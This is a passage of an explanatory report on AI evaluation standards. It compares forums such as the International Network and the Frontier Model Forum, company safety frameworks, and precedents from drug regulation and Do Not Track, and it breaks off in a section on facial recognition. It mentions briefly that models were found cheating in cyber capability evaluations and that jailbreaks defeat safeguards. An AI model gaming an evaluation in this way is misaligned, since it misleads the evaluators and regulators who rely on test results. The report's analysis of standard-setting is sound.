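# Do multi-stakeholder forums reach substantive or only procedural agreement on AI evaluation standards?

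## Evaluation standards, the forums that write them, and two kinds of agreement

An AI evaluation standard is a shared written rule or recommendation on how to test an AI model, how to report the result, or what follows from it. Such standards matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because developers and governments rely on test results to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The companies that build these models meet with government institutes, regulators, outside testing organisations, academics and civil society groups in several forums to write standards. People disagree about whether the participants settle technical questions or agree mainly that testers should plan, document and report their work, leaving the technical questions to whoever runs the test.

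In December 2025 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the European Union, met in San Diego and exchanged views with researchers and companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the group, published the outcome in February 2026 as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should specify a clear objective before they build or run a test and refer to it in their report. They also agreed that report templates are an effective way to make results easier to replicate. Participants did not reach consensus on how flexible a template should be.

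Hardly any evaluator would defend testing a model for no reason, so accepting the point about objectives requires little change. But a rigid template with a compulsory field for the computing budget would force an evaluator that had always kept this figure private to disclose it or visibly depart from the template, whereas a flexible template would let the evaluator omit the field. The disagreement may not come from secrecy, however. AISI attributed it to the wide range of evaluations, and a template that suits a set of exam-style questions may well be a poor fit for a week-long test of an autonomous agent.

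### What a standard could fix

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack. For the answer to mean much, someone has to decide at least seven things: the construct, tasks, elicitation, scoring, threshold, reporting, and the evaluator's access to the model. A standard could fix any of these or leave it open.

The construct is the specific capability or tendency that the test should measure. "Cyber capability" is too broad to be a construct. AISI uses both capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text, and simulations of attacks that take many steps. A model can be good at the short exercise and poor at the long one, so an evaluator told only to "test cyber capability" can pick whichever it prefers.

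A standard can also cover the tasks, including how hard they are, which languages they use, how close they are to real use, and whether the evaluator publishes them. Publishing tasks lets others repeat the test, but it also lets developers train towards it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this trade-off by simulating six model developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the press, funders and 51 groups of consumers over 40 rounds. In each round, the developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work, and used errors in their score predictions to learn which skills each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) rewarded. When the evaluator withheld its test items and their weighting, the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks and widened on a few. Dave and colleagues offer this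 as a source of hypotheses and concede that their modelling assumptions partly define the gap, so it is weak evidence about the real market. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a rule on publishing tasks would help some developers and hurt others, and a forum may find it hard to agree on such a rule.

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. Loose wording does the most damage to comparisons here. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 20% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. An evaluator who allows one attempt will find a 20% chance of success,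 while one who allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will find a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts tend to fail for shared reasons, so the true gain is usually smaller, but the two reports would still seem to describe different models even though neither evaluator made a mistake.

Scoring turns the record of what the model did into a result. This takes judgement when a model reaches the goal by a route that the task's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. One evaluator could count such a run as a success because the model reached the goal, another could count it as a failure, and a third could discard it. A standard would have to specify how to score these runs and also who does the scoring, since many evaluators now leave much of it to another language model.

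The threshold is the test result at which a developer or regulator must act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. So far developers have largely written their own thresholds. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies had promised such policies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. All the policies in METR's first edition, from August 2024, used capability thresholds. A common threshold would cost developers more than anything else a forum could agree on, because certain test results would then require them to take expensive action.

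Reporting concerns which methods, results and uncertainties the evaluator discloses, and to whom. Regulators depend on it heavily because, in Dave and colleagues' map of the field, they cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and act on public scores, audits, incident reports and press coverage. But full disclosure carries risks. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian member of the International Network argues for maximum transparency but would still withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber hazards and insights into jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards).

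How much of this an outsider can do depends on access. An evaluator may get only the public interface to the finished product, or may get several weeks with an unreleased version that has its safeguards switched off, along with the developer's internal records. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from the developers whose models they assess. They also note that third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims) have proposed minimum conditions for independent work. These conditions, from the AI Evaluator Forum, cover model access, contingent compensation and recusal (when an evaluator should stand aside).

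### Who writes the standards

The EU's AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model carries systemic risk to test it by standardised protocols, as Dave and colleagues point out, so who writes those protocols matters legally in at least one large market. There is no settled definition of a standard. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, Roberts and Ziosi use the narrow definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. They add that industry consortia and government institutes now produce guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often function much as formal standards do. Much of the existing material on frontier models is of this informal kind, so a wider definition that includes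 it is more useful for examining what forums agree on.

| Forum | Who takes part | Output | Legal status | Place in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Government institutes and bodies from nine countries and the EU; companies, researchers and civil society groups attend some meetings | Lists of agreed practices; best-practice guidance | Voluntary | Multi-stakeholder in its meetings, governmental in its membership |
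| NIST AI Consortium (US) | Around 280 companies, universities and other organisations | Draft standards, documentation templates | Voluntary; drafts go on to standards bodies | Multi-stakeholder, with little public record |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models | Issue briefs, technical reports | Voluntary | Comparison: companies only |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Third-party evaluators | Minimum conditions for independent evaluation | Voluntary | Comparison: evaluators only |
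| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, with experts from industry, government, universities and civil society | International standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Multi-stakeholder |
| CEN-CENELEC | European national standards bodies, with a similar mix of experts | European standards in support of the AI Act | Voluntary; use can give a presumption of conformity with the Act | Multi-stakeholder |
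| Drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers, academics, civil society groups and public bodies, with independent experts as drafters | A code with a chapter on safety and security | Voluntary to sign; signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act | Multi-stakeholder |
| Expert surveys | Individual experts, often anonymous to each other | Ratings of proposed statements | None | Comparison: nobody has to accept a common text |

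A forum counts as multi-stakeholder if at least two of the following take part: developers, public agencies, outside evaluators, academics and civil society. The International Network is a borderline case. NIST, the US government's measurement agency, describes it in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) as a group of government bodies, and the points of consensus are its members'. But representatives of industry and other technical organisations joined the talks in San Diego, and AISI reports that industry leaders and civil society organisations attended the next summer's gathering in Seoul, where the Network presented its first guidance document. Companies can therefore influence a text without putting their names to it, so the Network's process is multi-stakeholder even though its positions belong to governments.

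The groups with one kind of member help show whether mixed interests weaken an agreement. If companies can agree on a computing budget for a test, but a mixed forum can agree only that evaluators should report their budget, the mix of interests is a likely cause of the weaker text. If the companies can't agree on a budget either, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the state of the science. Surveys can also find agreement that the experts' employers would not sign, because an expert who rates a statement anonymously concedes nothing by agreeing with it.

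There is less to say about the NIST AI Consortium than its size suggests. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six task groups, including one that will prepare "zero drafts" of testing standards for submission to the private-sector standards process and another that will develop templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Roberts and Ziosi likewise found very little public data on how formal bodies develop standards, including, for many institutions, which organisations proposed a standard and took part in drafting it. Anyone who wants to know what a participant gave up in the negotiations therefore has to work largely from the finished text.

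Two of the names have changed recently. The International Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its San Diego meeting, when it took its present name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change fits an order by President Trump, described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Documents from before the autumn of 2026 use CAISI for the same office.

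AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, found the renamed institute without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Even before then, it could only advise. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, so two of the Network's most prominent members could not impose the Network's recommendations on a developer.

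### What the word "consensus" lets through

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the shared vocabulary of standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the concerned interests. The definition also requires an effort to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

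The qualifying words in the definition limit which opposition can block consensus. Opposition must be sustained, so a delegation that objects and later gives up does not block anything. It must also concern a substantial issue and come from an important part of the interests, and in practice the people who run the committee judge both. Groups that cannot afford to attend cannot sustain opposition, though the duty to seek all views gives them a claim to be heard. The definition does not require anyone to like the text, and it does not specify how precise the text must be.

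Because of this silence, a drafter who meets resistance can end it by persuading the objector or by softening the sentence. Suppose a draft requires ten attempts per task, and one company says that ten is too expensive. Evidence that results are unreliable below ten might win the company over; replacing "ten attempts" with "an appropriate number of attempts" would certainly do so. Either way, the opposition stops and the text has the same claim to consensus. Brokered consensus is a convenient term for a common position that a convener or drafter obtains by discussion and redrafting until no party objects strongly. The resulting rule can be precise or vague, and readers cannot tell which from the label "consensus" on the cover.

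The definition also works against vagueness in one respect, because it denies a lone objector a veto. ISO and IEC add a vote at the later stages, in which a draft standard passes if two thirds of the votes of the participating national members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A committee could therefore adopt a demanding test protocol even if a few members objected. If AI evaluation standards are loose, the consensus rule alone cannot explain why, and an explanation must also consider how widespread the objections were and how hard the drafters were willing to push.

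Forums outside the formal bodies may lack even this much structure. AISI used the word "consensus" in its account of the San Diego meeting without defining it, and NIST referred to a "preliminary consensus". The published accounts do not show whether every institute actively supported each of the eight areas of agreement or whether some simply did not object.

### Procedural and substantive agreement

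Procedural agreement is agreement on the steps to follow or the facts to report, and it leaves the technical choices to each party. Substantive agreement fixes a technical choice or a consequence, ruling out something a participant could do before. "State how many attempts you gave the model" is a procedural requirement. "Give the model at least ten attempts" is substantive because an evaluator that used to stop after one can no longer do so and claim to follow the standard.

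Real texts are seldom as clear as these two. A sentence can read like a technical rule but have no effect ("give the model at least one attempt"), and a duty to disclose can be a heavy burden for a company that has kept its methods to itself. Since wording is a poor guide, this report uses four questions instead. They are a working test made for this report, and no standards body has adopted them.

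1. Does the text rule out something that a participant did or wanted to do?
2. Would two evaluators who follow it get comparable results on one model?
3. Does it say what result requires action?
4. Can an outsider check that it was followed?

We need to know what participants did before a rule to judge whether it rules anything out. A ban on pay that depends on the test result is a real concession if some evaluators had been taking such pay, but only describes existing habits if none had. The question includes the words "or wanted to do" because a rule can also block a plan. A minimum testing period constrains a company that intended to halve its testing time next year, even if its current practice already meets the minimum. Intentions are hard to establish from outside, so the answer will often be provisional.

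Results can be comparable without being identical. If an evaluator runs 100 independent tasks and the model solves about half of them, chance gives the score a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The difference between two such evaluators' scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points would not be unusual. A gap like the one between 20% and 89% in the example of the ten attempts is too large to be chance, and a text that permits it has failed to standardise the measurement. The question is strict because the answer is yes only if the text specifies all of the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring.

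A standard meets the test for action only if it names a result and a consequence. An instruction to "define appropriate thresholds" does not, because it leaves the decision to the developer. Even a standard that names both may constrain developers less than it seems to. Suppose it requires extra safeguards for any model that solves a given attack task more than half the time, but has no rules for elicitation. The developer of the model in the example can allow one attempt, report 20% and release the model without the safeguards, although it would far exceed the threshold with ten attempts. A standard that specifies action without making results comparable therefore achieves very little.

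Checking from outside requires a public record or an auditor with enough access. Whether outsiders can check may change even when the text stays the same. When the US institute stopped publishing its model assessments, for example, outsiders lost a way to compare a developer's claims with someone else's measurements. For the formal standards, Roberts and Ziosi found that there are no public datasets on who adopts which standard.

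The test covers what a text decides, not whether the decisions are wise, so a forum could pass on all four counts and still set the wrong tasks for a decade. A failure also doesn't show why a text left something open. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, called the measurement of AI safety relatively immature, with little scientific consensus for researchers to draw on. If nobody knows the right number of attempts, a careful drafter may have good reasons not to specify one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a related distinction between problems that reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus and those that arise because AI safety practice fits badly with established risk management. A clause can also be left open because a party with something to lose got its way.

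A single verdict on a whole document makes little sense, because the document may settle one issue and leave another open. For example, a code might require every developer to publish the number of attempts, computing budget, scoring rule and result for each test of a dangerous capability, but let each developer set its own thresholds. The code would do well on reporting, because developers that had kept these figures private would have to publish them, and anyone could check whether they had. But it would settle nothing about thresholds, since two developers could publish the same score and both follow the code even if one held its model back and the other released it.

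## The view that forums reach real technical agreement

People who think the forums settle technical questions tend to work in the forums or compare the texts they produce. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in July 2024 that safety researchers had "started to align" on early best practices for evaluations, despite the immature science. Chris Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* credited the Forum with a key role in pioneering safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they test for severe risks and respond to the results. NIST, a government agency, similarly said that the preliminary consensus in the International Network reflected much of the work already under way at CAISI, including a draft on automated benchmark evaluations.

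On this view, agreement comes from what practitioners already do, and early texts are loosely worded because the field is young. Both organisations benefit from appearing successful, so their announcements are weak evidence. The better case rests on the participants' incentives, the similarity of the texts, and what happened in another industry.

### A shared interest in a common format

Suppose two labs must each choose report format A or B. Format A is close to the first lab's current format, and B is close to the second's. If the labs choose differently, nobody can compare their reports and neither gains anything. The first number in each cell is the first lab's payoff.

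| | Second lab chooses A | Second lab chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First lab chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First lab chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each lab prefers its own format but would rather adopt the other's than have no common format. If the first lab announces that it will use its format, A, and the second believes it, the second gets 2 by adopting A and 0 by keeping its own format, B. The first lab has no reason to break its word, since its payoff would drop from 3 to 0. An agreement on A therefore holds without a regulator or penalty, and so does an agreement on B.

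Labs that can't talk to each other have to guess which format the other will choose. The game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither lab gains by departing alone) in which each lab picks its own favourite with probability 3/5. The first lab then expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from choosing A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from choosing B, so it has no reason to prefer either. The labs end up with the same format only 48% of the time, and each expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both used the other lab's favourite. If they meet and toss a coin to choose the format, each expects 2.5. A forum with no powers can therefore still benefit its members a good deal.

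Several parts of an evaluation resemble this game, including the names for kinds of test and the scales for rating severity. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum sorted biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises (in which people attack the model interactively) and controlled studies (which compare people who have the model with people who don't). Hardly any company loses by adopting these labels. When the Forum produced a shared method for rating how serious a bypass of a model's cyber safeguards is, Amazon commented that the industry had lacked an agreed one.

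Evidence on report formats is also at least partly consistent with this view. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. The lack of a common format could explain these differences, though each lab may also have left out whatever it preferred to keep private.

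Privacy concerns can remove a lab's reason to agree on a common format. Suppose both formats require labs to disclose the computing budget, and doing so lowers the second lab's payoff by 4 points, to −2 under format A and −1 under format B. It now prefers no common format, and talking won't change that. The Frontier Model Forum responded to this kind of problem by dividing the information. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three preliminary tiers that member firms worked out for biological evaluations: what to tell the public, what to tell only trusted experts, and what to keep private.

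Having no agreement may also be worse for the labs than the zero in the table suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, discusses the compliance burden that differing state rules place on companies. If filling in different forms for different regulators lowered the second lab's payoff by 3 points, it would accept either format, even with the unwelcome field. But the game still fits thresholds poorly, because a lab whose rival has promised to hold back dangerous models may do best by releasing its own. Unlike a promise about formats, a promise about thresholds is therefore not self-enforcing.

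### Similar frameworks from different companies

The policies that companies publish separately have a lot in common. The first edition of METR's comparison of these policies covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For the December 2025 edition, METR counted how many of twelve companies' policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
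| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

Each of the nine elements appears in a majority of the policies. Full elicitation is the least common. Three elements appear in every policy, and two of those concern how a company runs and revises its policy.

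Some of the elicitation clauses agree on technical points. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to test models with their refusals largely removed, a rule that a company would break if it tested only its finished product with all safeguards on. Anthropic and Microsoft both tied the effort to the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also both used a six-month interval. Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, and Microsoft planned a first-stage check at least every six months. But none of the elicitation passages that METR quotes sets a number of attempts or a computing budget.

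The best example of agreement on substance concerns biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published in May 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, compares the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds slight variations on one idea: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum also consulted academics and government participants. This agreement is much more specific than one to "assess biological risk", because it identifies whose abilities matter and requires a comparison. Testing only whether a model can recite facts about pathogens would not measure whether it gives this help.

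The Forum acknowledged that the six companies had not agreed on what their thresholds mean or which baseline to use. The thresholds use words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which each company defines for itself. OpenAI compared its model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023. For example, if 10% of novices could plan a laboratory procedure with the 2021 tools, 15% with the 2023 resources and 24% with the model, the model would multiply success by 2.4 against the older baseline and by 1.6 against the newer one. If both companies privately regarded a doubling as significant, the model would cross the threshold under OpenAI's method but not under Anthropic's.

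*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established risk-management standards, such as ISO 31000 and the standard for medical devices. The five frameworks share an outline that covers severe risks, thresholds for them, evaluation methods, and decisions about safeguards and release. They tend to lack an explicit definition of risk, reasons for their choice of thresholds, and a way to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from a test score. When a company uses several kinds of evidence, its framework often has no rule for combining them.

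Ziosi and colleagues report that the aviation industry limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An engineer can work back from that figure to how reliable a part must be, which isn't possible with a threshold such as "significant" help to a novice. But the company frameworks include some useful practices that general risk-management standards rarely mention, such as a simple early test whose result triggers a deeper one. Ziosi and colleagues think combining the two traditions is a promising route to more harmonised practice, which is roughly what supporters of this view expect the forums to do.

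*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also offers some support for this view, although its marks are harsher. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. But a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%. Much of what the frameworks lack is therefore already in a competitor's framework, and companies could agree on it without inventing anything. This combined score was lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%, so copying the best practices would help least with evaluation standards.

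This similarity may reflect copying. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the companies at the Seoul summit promised to write them before most had done so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), over half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, when the three early ones were already public. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the shared elements are right, because the companies may not have arrived at them independently.

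Copying is better evidence that companies agree on a clause than that the clause is right, though, because a company that copies one accepts it in public and could have left it out. Laws converge in the same way. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York's law on frontier models at first differed markedly from California's in its definitions, obligations and penalties, until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two largely into line. In the coordination game, a lab even does better by adopting its rival's format than by insisting on its own and ending up alone.

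The similarity among the companies' policies is real evidence that many companies will accept a common outline, but weaker evidence that they will accept its most demanding parts. Five of the twelve companies had no clause on full elicitation. CSIS reports that legislators in both California and New York dropped from their bills a requirement to use third-party evaluators. Illinois has since approved a bill that includes one. The comparisons also omit companies that published no framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

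### The precedent of drug regulation

Supporters of this view can also point to an industry where competitors and regulators did get down to technical detail. In 1990 drug regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Manufacturers had been repeating tests to satisfy each region's rules. Industry organisations from all three regions took part alongside the regulators, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, and in 2015 the group became an association under Swiss law, with an Assembly of members. A new guideline goes through five steps, the first two of which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, sets out in a handbook:

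1. An expert working group prepares a technical document that its members can all accept.
2. The Assembly decides whether there is enough scientific consensus to proceed, and the regulators then adopt a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator circulates the draft for public comment under its own procedures.
4. The regulatory members adopt the final text.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect through its national or regional procedures.

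Industry has the most power to block a guideline at the start, when the working group needs consensus and a manufacturers' expert with a serious objection can hold up a draft. ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines Present Initiatives* notes that the regulators decide on final adoption and must then implement the guideline. Companies that want to sell a medicine in those regulators' markets have strong reasons to follow it.

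The ICH has produced about 70 guidelines on all aspects of developing medicines for people, according to the US FDA. Some set a common format. The electronic common technical document, for instance, lets a company submit its data in a form that regulators in every ICH region accept. Others address scientific questions. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* records that in March 2025 the Assembly endorsed a draft on when a company that has tested one strength of a tablet can skip the usual human studies for other strengths. This draft sets out what evidence is enough, much as a rule on elicitation would for an AI evaluation.

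Even here, a harmonised text doesn't always mean common definitions. The European Pharmaceutical Review's *ICH to implement M14 Guideline for post-marketing safety submissions* describes a guideline on safety studies that use data from ordinary medical care. The guideline's drafters allowed for regional differences in how regulators define such data.

A critic can fairly object that industry shaped the content. Manufacturers' experts help write the first draft, and they know more than most outsiders about what each test costs. ISPE notes that companies outside the process also usually comment through an industry association. Avoiding a duplicate trial saves companies money, and an expert who wants to drop a test to save money can often find a scientific reason too. The consensus draft may therefore already exclude stricter options when the public first sees it.

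Defenders can reply that regulators make the final decision, that outsiders can criticize the draft during the comment period, and that fewer duplicate trials also spare patients and animals. These are strong points, but they don't rule out industry influence during drafting, when experts choose which options to put forward. Even so, that influence may not matter much to whether mixed forums can reach substantive agreement, because a guideline can be precise and still too lenient. If industry bargained over which studies to require, the forum was deciding a substantive question.

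The ICH shows that companies and public agencies can write detailed technical rules together, but it gives less reason to expect this in AI, where two conditions that held for drugs are missing. Drug regulators could already refuse to approve a medicine before 1990, so a manufacturer that ignored their common guideline risked losing a market. The American and British AI institutes can't refuse a model in this way. Drug developers also had decades of trials to draw on, whereas the Forum's members can't yet say how much help to a novice is significant.

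### More detail with each round

If this view is right, successive texts should become more specific. A forum might agree first on terms, then on a construct to measure, then on a baseline and an elicitation method, and finally on a result that requires action. The titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* match the early steps. In October 2023 the Forum asked what red teaming is, in July 2024 it listed general best practices, and by July 2026 it was covering multilingual evaluations for weapons and advanced cyber risks.

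However, a document with a narrower title doesn't necessarily set a tighter rule. In May 2025, the Forum's biosafety brief listed two unsettled questions: what counts as significant help, and which baseline to use. The Forum's publication list through July 2026 includes no later brief devoted to biosafety thresholds. The companies' own frameworks are similarly mixed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions had weakened some commitments or made them less specific, without a clear justification. A fair test of the prediction would be whether the next biosafety text sets a baseline year and a size of effect that every member must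 use.

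## The view that forums agree only on procedure

Sceptics doubt that the next biosafety text will set a baseline year or an effect size for every company, because a company that would be worse off under those terms can refuse to sign. Much of their evidence comes from outside AI. When Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of US consumer groups, left government-sponsored talks on facial recognition, she wrote that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business (*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, 2015). The human rights organisation MSI Integrity reviewed 40 voluntary initiatives in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) and reached a similar conclusion. In AI, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that frontier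 companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and which results reach the public.

These critics see some value in forums. MSI Integrity credits them with building trust and helping participants learn from each other. But the critics doubt that a forum that depends on companies' consent will adopt a rule that heavily burdens those companies.

People who hold this view can also accept that labs gain from a common report format. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that let products or organisations work together from standards that limit harm to others. A railway company has its own reason to adopt its neighbours' gauge, since its trains can't otherwise run on their tracks. But a company that tests its model less thoroughly saves money while other people bear part of the risk. Roberts and Ziosi put AI safety standards in this second group, which companies typically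 adopt only under pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion.

### Why a consent rule favours vague wording

Suppose five parties are negotiating how many days of guaranteed access outside evaluators should get before a model's release. One would accept any period up to 5 days, and the others would accept up to 10, 20, 30 and 60 days. The result depends on how many of them must agree.

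| Decision rule | Parties that must accept | Longest period that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must consent | 5 of 5 | 5 days |
| ISO/IEC vote (two thirds in favour, at most a quarter against) | 4 of 5 | 10 days |
| Simple majority | 3 of 5 | 20 days |

If everyone must consent, the least willing of the five parties sets the rule, even if the other four would go further. That explains why the number of days would be low, but not why the text would leave it out. To explain that, we have to compare the 5-day rule with a promise of "sufficient time".

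The party with the 5-day limit prefers a promise of "sufficient time" because it can go on giving evaluators two days. The party that wanted 60 days may prefer it too. Under a 5-day rule, a company that gave exactly five days could claim to meet the agreed standard, whereas "sufficient time" lets a critic argue that five days was too few. The convener gets a text with five signatures. All of them therefore have a reason to drop the number, which leaves the length of access unsettled, since two days and 60 days both comply. Vague wording is the easiest way to get everyone to sign, but it isn't inevitable, because the stricter parties might think five guaranteed days better than none and insist on them.

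Majority voting helps less than the table suggests if parties can leave. Suppose three of the five adopt the 20-day rule and the party with the 5-day limit leaves. If that party develops one of the leading models, evaluators lose guaranteed access where it matters most, and the others may offer five days to bring it back. A rival forum strengthens the departing party's position further. If the rival would give it the same public credit for three days of access, it has no reason to accept five, and the longest period all five can agree on falls to three.

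AI companies can choose among formal standards bodies, industry consortia and government institutes, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that the overlap in these forums' work creates opportunities for forum shopping. Their interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal bodies and worked on governance in faster-moving institutions. But the interviewees attributed this to a lack of tradition and incentive, so it is weak evidence that the companies were looking for the most lenient rules.

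### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting to tell websites that a user did not want companies to follow their activity from site to site. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, convened a group to define it in September 2011. The group drafted one document on the signal and another on what a company must do on receiving it. Sixty representatives of browser makers, other industries, privacy groups, universities and policymakers attended its fourth meeting, in Washington in April 2012. Mozilla's *Zeroing in on DNT:1* (2012) reported that the participants were close to a complete technical design.

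They were much further apart on what companies would have to do. John Simpson, a privacy campaigner in the group, wrote in Consumer Watchdog's *Is a Do Not Track Agreement Possible?* that the online industry wanted to change its practices as little as possible. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a trade body, later proposed a compromise that would have limited how companies kept the addresses of pages a user had visited, but let them go on recording presumed interests, such as travel. The group rejected this in July 2013, after nearly two years, eight in-person meetings and thousands of emails, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013).

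The DAA withdrew on 17 September, complaining that the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and announced that it would convene its own forum. Peter Swire (2013), a law professor and the group's co-chair, replied that he no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support. *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* (2013), a newsletter item, reported a poll of participants that autumn in which a small majority of the 43 respondents wanted to continue in some form, but nearly half had no confidence in the process.

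The DAA blamed the procedure and accused Swire of rejecting its proposals out of hand. Swire answered that the co-chairs had given their reasons in about 40 pages, and that consumer advocates had complained that too much time was spent on the DAA's ideas. But Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford participant who resigned that summer, also thought the group lacked clear rules for making decisions. Poor procedure may have contributed to the breakdown. Clearer rules would have settled the choice of draft sooner, but the DAA could still have left.

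The group continued, and some advertising bodies that belonged to the DAA initially stayed in it. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), its final text on companies' duties, is specific. It defines tracking as collecting data on a user's activity across distinct contexts and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where it occurred. A third-party company that receives the signal must not track the user unless the user consents, the data can no longer identify anyone, or the purpose falls under one of four exceptions, such as security or billing. However, W3C recorded that it could not take the document further because too few companies had adopted these practices, and it closed the group in January 2019.

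This forum wrote a precise text, so the simplest version of the sceptics' claim, that mixed forums can only write vague ones, is wrong. But it couldn't get enough companies to follow the text. IAPP's *Do Not Track 2.0*, written before the group closed, had already described what remained as a mechanism for transparency rather than a broad voluntary regime. Even under the final text, a company that ignores the signal need only notify the user's browser and list its reasons in its privacy policy.

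### Facial recognition

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies and privacy advocates together in February 2014 to write a voluntary code on facial recognition. Hunton Privacy Blog's *NTIA Releases Facial Recognition Technology Best Practices* (2016) traces the project to a 2012 White House privacy framework that directed the agency to oversee such codes.

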